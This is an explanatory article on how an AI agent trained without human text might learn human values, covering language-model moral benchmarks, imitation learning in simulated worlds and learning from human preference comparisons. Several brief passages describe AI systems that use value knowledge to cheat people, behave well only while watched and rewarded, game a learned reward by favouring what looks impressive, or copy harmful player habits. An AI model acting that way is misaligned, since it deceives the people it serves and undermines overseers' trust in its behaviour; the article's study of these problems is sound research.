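# How an AI agent trained without human text could learn human values

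## What a text-free agent is and what a language model knows about human values

Value learning is AI research on how a machine could find out what people value and then act on it. For a long time nobody had a good answer even to the first part. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, list what researchers expected it to take: moral theory written in by programmers, values inferred from people's choices, or a machine counterpart to how humans pick up morals, which nobody had yet invented. Then companies trained language models to predict internet-scale collections of human writing, and the models turned out to predict many of people's moral judgements too.

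An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world, and never reads anything, gets none of the knowledge of human values that a language model gets from text. It could become very capable and still have no basis for predicting that people resent being lied to. It has to learn about human values directly from people, by copying them, noting what they approve of, working beside them or watching them.

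### Agents, rewards and language models

An agent repeatedly takes in observations and picks actions. Its policy is its rule for picking an action given what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is a way of getting a good policy without writing one by hand. The designer supplies a reward function, which scores situations or actions. The agent tries things, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, likens this to operant conditioning, the psychologists' method of shaping behaviour with rewards.

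The word "value" also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, and it invites confusion. Reward is what the agent gets now. The value of a situation s is the reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next steps, E is an average over what may happen under the current policy, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. The square beside the exit gives no reward but has a value of 1. The square before it has a value of 0.9, and the one before that has a value of 0.81.

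Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, builds a theory of human values on this distinction. He suggests that a human value is a concept covering the kinds of situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. It does not follow that an artificial agent in a maze would form comparable values. Its value function reflects whatever helped it score, and people affect that function only if the reward depends on them or they happen to be in the agent's way.

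Engineers pretrain a language model by adjusting a neural network to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in a huge body of writing from the ones before. Nobody has to label the text as morally right or wrong, but human writing is full of complaint, apology and advice, so the network predicts it better if it can predict what the writer will object to. Companies then train the model further on sample instructions and on people's ratings of its answers.

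It is hard to say how much of the moral knowledge comes from each stage, but some evidence suggests that plain text prediction supplies much of it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the early project *Delphi* trained a model directly on 1.75 million human moral judgements, most of them from educated Americans doing paid online work. Later models mostly did without such a collection. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a simple linear readout of a model's internal activity recovered moral themes such as care or fairness, which suggests that these categories can form without explicit moral teaching.

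### Text-free and wordless agents

A text-free agent is an AI agent whose training includes no corpus of human writing. It may still exchange words with people it meets. Someone in the simulated world might say "leave that, it's Anna's", and the agent might gradually learn what such remarks are associated with. A wordless agent is a text-free agent that exchanges no words with anyone.

An agent can learn from one spoken sentence a fact about ownership that hours of watching might not reveal. Most agents that researchers have built in simulated worlds used some typed language, usually instructions or questions from a human partner, so their results do not carry over to agents that use no language without further argument.

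Until recently, most work on text-free agents was games research. In April 2026 the London company Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion to build one with far wider abilities. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $5.1 billion and calls the round the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. He wants to build a "superlearner" that keeps discovering knowledge and skills without human data.

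*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's two lead investors, describes a plan with no pretraining and no imitation, only an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the UK government's announcement of public money for the company, says only that the systems will not train *only* on existing data. It is therefore not certain that the company's first systems will be text-free in the strict sense, although that is the stated ambition.

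Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted in an earlier paper that experience would overtake human data as the main source of progress (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*). The same paper includes a proposal for tying an agent's reward to what people want. Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, also to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

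According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed believe the world is far more complex than any simulator. They differ from Silver's backers on this point, and the difference matters a good deal for values. If they are right about physics, they are surely right about people. A simulated world contains people, or passable imitations of them, only if its builders include them. An agent trained in a world without them has nothing to learn human values from, however capable it becomes.

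### Three things that "learning values" can mean

Value knowledge is the ability to predict what people want, approve of and object to. A machine that learned to do this might use it to help people, but it could also use it to cheat them, as a swindler does.

A machine might also act in line with what people value because doing so earns reward, much as a shop assistant may be polite because the manager is in the room. Such a machine could meet Sotala's definition of value learning, which covers both learning values and acting on them.

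Caring about people requires more than acting well. The machine would have to pursue people's interests for their own sake, so that it still behaves well when good behavior is no longer rewarded. The difference is hard to test because a machine that cares and one that merely acts well look the same from outside as long as the rewards don't change.

An argument over these distinctions began in 2023. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already tell good outcomes from bad about as well as most people, and that anyone could ask it and inspect the answer. Barnett took this as evidence against older warnings that human values would be extremely hard to specify to a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others who had given those warnings replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and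 that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

The dispute over who had predicted what is now a matter of history, but both sides could assume that an AI had knowledge of human values or would come to have it. A text-free agent starts without that knowledge. The old reply also applies, since acquiring the knowledge, for example by observing people, would not by itself make the agent care about them.

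### Five kinds of value knowledge

"Human values" is too broad a target to measure an agent against. It is more useful to divide knowledge of values by how much of it shows in observable behaviour.

1. *What someone wants in a visible task.* A man with his arms full walks up to a closed cupboard. He wants it open.
2. *How people weigh their own gain against others'.* How much of a windfall will someone give up so that a stranger gets a share? Will they pay to see a cheat punished?
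3. *Everyday conventions.* People queue, lower their voices in a library, and do not laugh at funerals.
4. *Abstract and institutional concepts*, such as consent, promises and rights. A woman wheels a bicycle away from a rack. She may be stealing it or its owner may have lent it to her, and the two scenes can look identical, because what separates them is something the owner said last week.
5. *Reasons, and verdicts on rare, remote or imagined cases.*

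Sotala gives an example of why reasons belong on the list. American law once held that landowners controlled all the air above their land, which meant that a long aeroplane flight trespassed on many people's property. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only the preference ("owners control the air above their land") would have predicted the opposite ruling. Someone with some understanding of what land ownership is *for* could see that owners lose little when planes pass overhead, and that everyone gains. Sotala was criticising the economist's notion of preference, which covers what people choose but not why. The same criticism applies to any learner that stores only people's choices.

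### What language models score on conventions

Everyday conventions are the best-measured of the five. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to get 555 scenarios. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour in each scenario was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating.

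GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, less than those of any of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of participants.

The comparison with individuals somewhat favours the models, because they were asked to guess the average rating while the participants gave their own. A person with unusual tastes can give an unusual rating while knowing what most people think. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of the shared norm, which is partly right. The 89% does not depend on that argument, and it is the fairer standard for a text-free agent.

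People rated reading in church about 6.4 out of 9, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted an even lower rating. The researchers suggest that this gap probably arose because participants pictured hymn books and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points too low, although that is how a considerate person talks there. Someone who had sat through a few services and films would be less likely to make these mistakes, which makes the mistakes relevant to an agent that would learn by seeing. The models tended to err in the same direction, so the errors probably come from what they learned from text.

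The scores are much lower outside the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario, then checked whether the models got right how much societies differed and which societies were stricter about what.

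The spread in the models' estimates was 43% to 49% of the real spread. The correlation between estimated and measured differences averaged 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The models did much better on kissing and flirting, which people write about, than on talking or reading a newspaper. Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between them, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' estimates for the United States were the closest match to their answers in three of four cases and the second closest in the fourth.

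The survey is an imperfect benchmark because, on average, 70% of the respondents in a society were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. But the students' averages barely differed from those of the full samples, and telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers hardly improved its predictions. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to draw it out. Either way, the models' performance is a low standard for cultural range, and an agent that had spent time among Algerians might well exceed it for Algeria.

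### Promises, reasons and hard cases

The evidence is thinner for abstract and institutional concepts. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge the same 500 short moral items and explain their judgments in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Some items were about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of items. The human annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate, so the models have little room left to improve on verdicts.

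The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one item, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay cash at the toll booth?" and answers, "No, because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't affect whether the driver should pay the toll. Across all the excuse items, the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant" (38%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Where an item raised a moral principle, the annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other, and the models cited it far less often than the annotators did.

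The importance of this difference is debatable, because people also disagree with each other about reasons. On the excuse items, the overlap between the principles that two annotators picked was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between an annotator and a model was only slightly lower, at 0.235. But the models consistently cite harm and disrespect more often than the annotators do, and cite the commitments people have made to each other less often. The annotators were five people from central Europe, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The reason a model gives also may not be what produced its verdict.

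Zhu and Lazar reach a more optimistic conclusion about reasons. They used *MoReBench*, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 cases, the free-form answers of three leading models covered 68 to 72% of the checklists. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into one answer, so they asked the models to write checklists too. These captured 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. On another 100 cases, across eleven models, considerations listed only by the models outnumbered those listed only by the philosophers by more than two to one.

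The results are harder to interpret because Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A model that has read enough may easily acquire a broad knowledge of moral considerations. It may also be that any long list of sensible considerations will include most of what a philosopher writes down, particularly when another language model judges the matches. Both explanations are probably true to some degree. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, and free-form answers require more weighing.

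Models match people's moral judgements less closely when people disagree. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote them so that a model would not recognise the source. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The models tracked people closely where nearly everyone agreed. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points across all the dilemmas, and by about 34 where opinion split evenly. Autonomy was by far the value the models mentioned most. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

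The models in that study are old by now (GPT-4o mini and o1 were among the best). The test also doesn't quite measure knowledge of values, because asking a model for its own verdict thirty times shows how much its verdicts vary, but not whether it could predict a split among people if asked. The same limitation applies to a result in *Agentic Large Language Models* on dilemmas about self-driving cars, where large models match people's average preferences but follow them almost without exception, while people are less consistent.

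Another weakness concerns language models' knowledge of human values itself. Zhu and Lazar cite work from 2026 in which emotional context with no moral bearing on a case shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Such shifts make the models unreliable predictors of human judgement, unless the same context shifts people's judgements by the same amount.

All of these tests are written, and they cover almost nothing at the top of the list. None of them tests whether a model knows how much money a person would give up for a stranger, or what the man with his arms full wants. The closest to a visual test is *EgoNormia*, in which a model is given first-person video and has to identify what the norms of the situation call for. Zhu and Lazar report that the best models that take both images and text still scored far below people on it.

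## Imitating people in a shared simulated world

Most people who see a man with his arms full at a closed cupboard will open it for him. An agent that copied people closely enough would open it too, without having read anything about manners. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind tried roughly this approach in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). They recorded pairs of people playing together in simulated rooms full of toys, then trained one neural network to imitate both players. The only text it learned from was what the players typed to each other and the short prompts they worked from.

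### One player asks and the other acts

The researchers called their simulated rooms the Playroom. Furniture, toys and household objects appear in a new arrangement each time, and each player steers a robot that can walk, pick things up and put them down. One player, the setter, gets a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects". The setter looks around and types a question or instruction that fits the room. The other player, the solver, answers it or carries it out. They have at most two minutes. The researchers had sorted the possible interactions into questions, instructions, play and dialogue, but used only questions and instructions.

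The researchers collected 610,608 episodes averaging 55 seconds each. Setters took about 26 seconds to look around and ask for something, and solvers took about 28 seconds to do it. The setters typed 320,144 distinct instructions. The network used the 550 or so most common words and treated all others as unknown.

In one episode, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift "the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard beside the same table. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard fitted the description, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane. Instructions are nearly always ambiguous in some way, and a network that copies solvers learns how people interpret them, including their wrong guesses.

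### Why the researchers began with imitation

A more direct way to teach an agent what people want is to let it try things, ask people whether they liked the result, and reward it accordingly. Abramson and colleagues rejected this as a starting point because an untrained agent almost never does anything worth praising. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts to give one positive verdict, and all the other verdicts are negative.

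A yes-or-no verdict cannot carry more information about the agent's behaviour than the entropy of the verdict itself, which is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. At p = 0.001 a verdict carries at most 0.011 bits. At p = 0.5 it can carry a full bit, almost ninety times as much. Judges could instead say which of two failed attempts was the better one. This helps, but the researchers still expected progress to stall early and the judging to take far too many hours.

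They also cited a result from reinforcement learning theory, the performance difference lemma, which relates the agent's shortfall to the places where it acts differently from a skilled person:

V(person) − V(agent) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [ h(a|s) − π(a|s) ] Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the person gets into situation s, h(a|s) and π(a|s) are the probabilities that the person and the agent choose action a there, and Q(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking that action and then continuing to act according to π. The sum runs over situations that skilled people get into. An untrained agent rarely stands beside a bed holding the right toy, so it gets little feedback on what to do next. But if the agent copies people's action probabilities, the bracketed term is zero in every situation and the gap disappears.

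Saving judges' time is a reason to start with imitation, but it isn't evidence that people's actions are a better guide to their values than their verdicts. The researchers expected verdicts to replace imitation once the agent was competent enough to be worth judging.

### Cloning, a stand-in partner and a reward for seeming human

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action a human took in the same situation. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

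L = −E[ Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) ]

where aₜ is what the human did at step t, o₁ to oₜ are everything the human had seen and read by then, and E is an average over the recordings. If a person grabbed a toy at some moment and the network had given that action a probability of 0.8, the moment adds 0.22 to the loss. If the network had given it 0.1, the moment adds 2.3. The formula has no term for whether grabbing the toy was a good idea.

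A cloned agent has trouble when it strays from what people do. If it turns a little too far, for example, it sees a view that no recording contains and is then more likely to make another mistake. In the worst case, its total shortfall compared with people grows with the square of the episode's length. The agent needs to practice acting in the room, ideally with a person there to give it instructions, but this would take more hours than people could provide.

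Abramson and colleagues therefore had the network play both parts. It acted as the setter when its input included a prompt and as a solver otherwise. One copy made up an instruction and another tried to carry it out. Early in training the setter copy gave impossible instructions, so in half of these practice episodes the researchers replayed a recording of a human setter instead.

The practising solver also needed a reward. This came from a second network, the discriminator, which looked at short clips of what a solver had seen, along with the instruction, and estimated the probability D that the solver was human. The reward was

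r = −ln(1 − D)

The solver earned a reward of 2.3 for a clip that the discriminator rated 90% likely to be human, and 0.1 for one that it rated 10% likely. The discriminator kept training on new clips, so the solver had to keep improving. The discriminator learned something about instructions as well as movement. In one clip, a solver was asked to put a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose as it found and placed the robot. The same clip earned a much lower reward when the instruction named a different colour.

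In a simpler test, where the task was always to put some object on a bed, an agent trained on the discriminator's reward without cloning never improved on its random starting point. This is probably because an untrained agent almost never does anything that looks human, which is also why human verdicts were ruled out.

This reward also measures how typical the agent's behavior is, so a clip of ordinary human fumbling can receive as much reward as one of ordinary competence.

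### What the judges thought

Human judges watched episodes and marked whether the solver had done what the setter asked.

| How the solver was trained | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning alone | 20% |
| With added exercises in matching words to what is in view | 37% |
| With the stand-in setter and the discriminator | 47% |
| With replayed human setters as well | 57% |
| Human solvers | over 90% |

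The best agent did slightly better, at 59%, when real people gave it instructions live. The judges were fairly consistent, with about 88% of individual verdicts on human solvers matching the majority.

The agents trained with the discriminator were worse than the cloned ones at predicting what people did next in recordings that neither had seen, yet judges rated them higher. Predicting people's movements and doing what people want are evidently different skills, even when the only task is fetching toys in a room, so an imitator's prediction score is not a reliable measure of what it knows about human values.

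Some of what the agent learned carried over to new cases. The researchers removed every training episode in which an orange duck appeared, about 23,000 of them, but kept other orange things and other ducks. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck, or name its colour, almost as well as one trained on everything. Agents also learned instructions about placing objects much faster when they had practised other instructions. These cases were new combinations of familiar parts. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could extend a reason to a new case, as the judges did when they decided that landowners don't own the sky.

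### The Playhouse

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes a larger and simpler follow-up by the same group. The team recorded 2.94 years of play in a house of several rooms, with 778,808 distinct instructions. Episodes lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each. The team dropped the discriminator and the stand-in setter, and trained the solver by behavioural cloning and by having it judge whether a picture and an instruction belonged together.

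People who gave this agent instructions, without trying to make it fail, judged it successful over 70% of the time, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers. The agent sometimes asked what an instruction meant. This resembles trying to find out what someone wants, but an imitator may ask only because people asked in similar situations.

The team then measured how much it would take to teach the agent something new. The agent could not clear a table when asked to, because nobody in the recordings had used the word "clear" that way. About one hour of demonstrations brought it close to the best performance possible on the task. Learning to handle a new object, a drum, took less than 12 hours. If visible conventions can be learned the same way as visible chores, an agent already familiar with its world might learn to queue by watching people do it for a few hours. The team did not try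 this, and queueing, unlike clearing a table, requires people to give something up.

### Copying because it pays

The Playroom agents imitated people because they were trained to. An agent trained only on reward can also learn to imitate, if imitation earns it reward. Ineffable Intelligence's agents may therefore learn to copy someone, even though its backers describe a plan with no imitation in it.

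Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent of this kind in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. The agent uses no language and was trained without human recordings. Its task is to visit a set of coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward of 1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. During training, a scripted bot that knew the order visited the spheres alongside the agent and disappeared at unpredictable moments.

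The researchers measured how much the agent took from its partner with

CT = ½ (F − S)/E + ½ (H − S)/E

where E is the expert's score, F is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, H is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and S is its score alone. An agent that merely tags along gets F = E, H = E/2 and S = 0, which gives 0.75. One that also remembers the route gets 1.

In a simple world with four spheres, the measure climbed to 0.75 during training and then towards 1, before falling towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to work out the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. In a related test with five spheres, agents scored zero if they had no memory, no expert, or no training in predicting the expert's position.

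The finished agent could follow a person it had never met and keep to the person's route after they left. The route can run in either direction, and in 1,000 trials with a scripted expert, the agent always went in the same direction as the expert. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied it and kept following it after the expert left, losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to the agent having met only near-perfect experts, and suggest training it with some who make mistakes or have different aims. They also note that their only human demonstrator was a member of the team.

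The agent uses the demonstrator to find its own reward. What the demonstrator wants matters here only because both score for the same route. A person who took a longer route to avoid trampling flowers would have taught the agent the detour but nothing about the flowers. The measure also fell because the agent stopped relying on its partner once it could manage alone, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping that such an agent would keep attending to people.

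### Cloning strangers from recordings

Arranging for people to play in pairs is expensive, while videos of people playing are plentiful online. But a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI inferred the missing actions for videos of the building game Minecraft. They paid people to play while software logged their key presses and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to guess the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. Seeing the later frames makes guessing much easier, and the network got 90.6% of key presses right. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

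The cloned policy could chop down trees and build simple things. Chopping a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which an agent pressing buttons at random will practically never produce. After further cloning on videos of the early game and then reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward. During the reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for drifting away from its cloned policy, because otherwise it forgot skills before they became useful. A penalty like this preserves copied habits in general, including those people would disapprove of.

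One of those habits was taking valuable items from village chests. After further training to imitate recordings of people building houses, the agent raided villages more often. Minecraft players often do this, and it harms nobody because the villagers are part of the game. The agent learned to expect this behavior from players, but it had no way to learn that they would behave differently if the villagers were real. Baker and colleagues warned that later versions of the method might end up "emulating inappropriate behavior".

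*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) extended the approach to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos that included a live on-screen picture of the player's controller, so that software could read which buttons were pressed. The model takes no language as input, though its vision network, SigLIP 2, was trained on captioned images. After further training on 30 hours of an unfamiliar game, the model completed up to 52% more tasks than one trained from scratch. The tasks covered combat, navigation and game-specific mechanics.

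NitroGen acts on a single frame. Magne and colleagues found no benefit in giving it earlier frames as well, presumably because the current screen in an action game usually shows a player enough to decide what to do. A single frame is much less likely to be enough for dealing with people, because it often matters who did what to whom a minute ago.

### The turn to language models

DeepMind also applied the Playroom method to commercial games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024) describes SIMA, an agent trained on recordings from more than ten 3D environments. SIMA followed short instructions, mostly ones that take less than ten seconds to carry out. On a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players assessed by the same strict judges and 11% for a version of SIMA that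 received no instructions. SIMA did 67% better on average than agents trained on a single game, and versions tested on a game they had never played could still navigate it.

SIMA learned language from scratch, but it used vision models that other researchers had pretrained, partly on pictures paired with text, and it did worse without them. It was therefore not quite a text-free agent. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) is not text-free at all, because it started from Gemini, Google's language model, and was trained further on human play. It roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA could do only two kinds of task, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

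Gemini models without the extra training succeeded at only 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks in the training games. Reading about the world evidently does little to help an agent act in it, and most of that ability came from copying players. The language model helped the agent understand requests that nobody had demonstrated, such as going to the house "colored like a ripe tomato".

The SIMA Team also let the agent improve itself in a new game, where Gemini proposed the tasks and scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. In the Playroom, both the stand-in setter and the judge came from imitating human players. Here a language model does both jobs, so any knowledge of what people would ask for or approve of comes largely from text. SIMA 2's successes therefore aren't evidence of what an agent could learn about people without text.

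The simulated worlds may soon also come from generative models. According to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, DeepMind's latest world model can generate interactive dialogue and add people to a scene on request, and the company says such worlds could train agents like SIMA. Each scene stays coherent for two minutes at most. An agent trained there would learn from a model's imitation of people, which may be accurate enough to teach it how to open cupboards, but it is much less certain that the imitation would accurately show what people resent.

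### What there was to learn about values

The simplest of the five kinds of value knowledge is knowing what someone wants in a visible task, and these agents clearly acquired some of it. An agent that brings the right toy most of the time can connect a request to the outcome that would satisfy it, at least when the request combines words and objects the agent already knows.

The setters were following prompts when they made requests, so a setter who asked for a ball had no use for it. The Playroom network learned how people phrase requests and carry them out, but it had little chance to learn what people ask for when left to themselves. The Playhouse agent had even less chance, because the team trained it only on the solver's side of the recordings.

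The recordings showed almost nothing about how people weigh their own gain against someone else's. The players had nothing to divide, so an agent couldn't learn fairness by imitating them. The solver gave up nothing by fetching a toy, and no two players wanted the same one. SIMA's results come from games with a single player. The sphere-following agent was scored separately from its partner, so neither could gain by making the other worse off.

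The recordings also contained little disapproval. Playroom setters typed about one message per episode, which was the instruction, so they seldom told solvers who got it wrong. Abramson and colleagues concede that imitation alone cannot distinguish skill from error, or determine "what is desirable or what is counterproductive". Their examples of error are misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention. A large enough collection of recordings partly solves this problem, because people tend to share skills but make different mistakes, so an agent that imitates them gives any particular mistake a low probability. More recordings don't help with behavior that most people engage in but few would defend, or with behavior that is fine in a game but wrong outside it.

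SIMA's developers dealt with the problem by choosing what the agent would see. They left out games with extreme violence and drew up "red-lines" for behaviour with DeepMind's ethics and safety teams, partly because the agent might learn from stereotyped characters and actions. The games they kept include one about a goat whose quests mostly involve "wreaking havoc" and another in which the player carries out heists. These games are harmless fun for players who already understand what theft is. The developers made the moral distinctions themselves before training began.

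These limits don't come from imitation itself. Language models also begin by imitating people, with almost the same loss, but the actions they predict are words. They learn more about values because people put their complaints, excuses and advice into words, and seldom express them through where they put a toy. (Whether an agent that began by imitating would *care* more about people than one driven by reward from the start is a separate question.) If a Playroom had one cake and two hungry players, the recordings would show people sharing, grabbing and objecting, and behavioural cloning could learn from them without any change to the method. None of these teams reports such an experiment.

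Abstract concepts such as stealing would remain difficult even then. To tell whether a woman wheeling a bicycle away from a rack is stealing it, an agent has to know whether the owner agreed last week to let her take it. NitroGen acts on a single frame and a Playhouse episode lasts five minutes, so neither covers events from a week earlier.

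## Learning from people's approval and disapproval

Recordings of people at play contain little disapproval, so an agent that only copies them seldom learns what people object to. It can learn this by acting and having a person judge what it did. An agent that sometimes snatches things from people could learn that they mind, even if it has no words for snatching or minding.

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can watch and judge. Researchers therefore ask people to judge a small sample and use those judgments to train a reward model, a network that predicts how the same people would have judged the rest. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores.

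### From a choice between two clips to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. After reading a short description of the task, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called it a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds.

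The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score. If the scores add up to R(A) for one clip and R(B) for the other, the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [ exp R(A) + exp R(B) ]

Suppose clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the person chooses A. If A totalled 4, the chance would be 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. In the 73% case, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

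Only the difference between the two clips' totals matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either clip was acceptable. For example, someone may prefer to see the agent shove a person rather than punch them without approving of shoving.

The formula also assumes a noisily rational judge, who chooses the better option more often than the worse one and errs most often when the two are close. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people sometimes get even obvious cases wrong. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, warns that the reward model may infer the wrong preferences if people's errors follow some other pattern. For example, if a judge always favours whatever looks impressive, the model will learn to reward looking impressive as if it were part of the goal.

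The agent kept acting while people judged clips of its behavior and the software fitted the reward model to their judgments. The software mostly picked pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, although in some tasks this worked less well than picking at random. In a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for getting closer to the car in front as well as for passing it.

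The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They had no reward function for backflips, but they could recognise a backflip when they saw one.

The method sometimes failed in odd ways when people made all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The agent had moved on to situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, where the reward model's scores were wrong. People therefore have to keep judging the agent's behavior as it changes.

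### Why a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Let W stand for what the judge wants and V for a yes-or-no verdict. The information that V gives about W is

I(V; W) = H(V) − H(V | W) ≤ H(V) ≤ log₂ 2 = 1 bit

H(V) is the verdict's entropy, which is at most one bit, and H(V | W) is the entropy that remains once the judge's wishes are known. The difference between them is the information the verdict gives about those wishes. Since H(V | W) can't be negative, that information can't exceed one bit. Ten verdicts can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 possible sets of wishes, and twenty can distinguish about a million.

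Judges' errors lower the limit. If one answer in ten is random, the judge gives the wrong answer at least 5% of the time, and a verdict can carry no more than about 0.71 bits.

The 900 backflip comparisons therefore carried at most 900 bits if the judge always picked a side, about as much as 113 typed characters. That was enough because the robot learned to move its body through its own practice, and the judge only had to show which movements were wanted. The same could hold for values. An agent that can already tell a hurt person from a pleased one by how they behave might need only a few judgments to learn which one people want to see. An agent that has never noticed the difference would need judgments on many separate cases, and might still miss what those cases have in common.

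### Marking progress and mistakes in the Playhouse

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) reports the largest test of learning from people's approval in a shared simulated world. The team started with the Playhouse agent it had trained by imitation.

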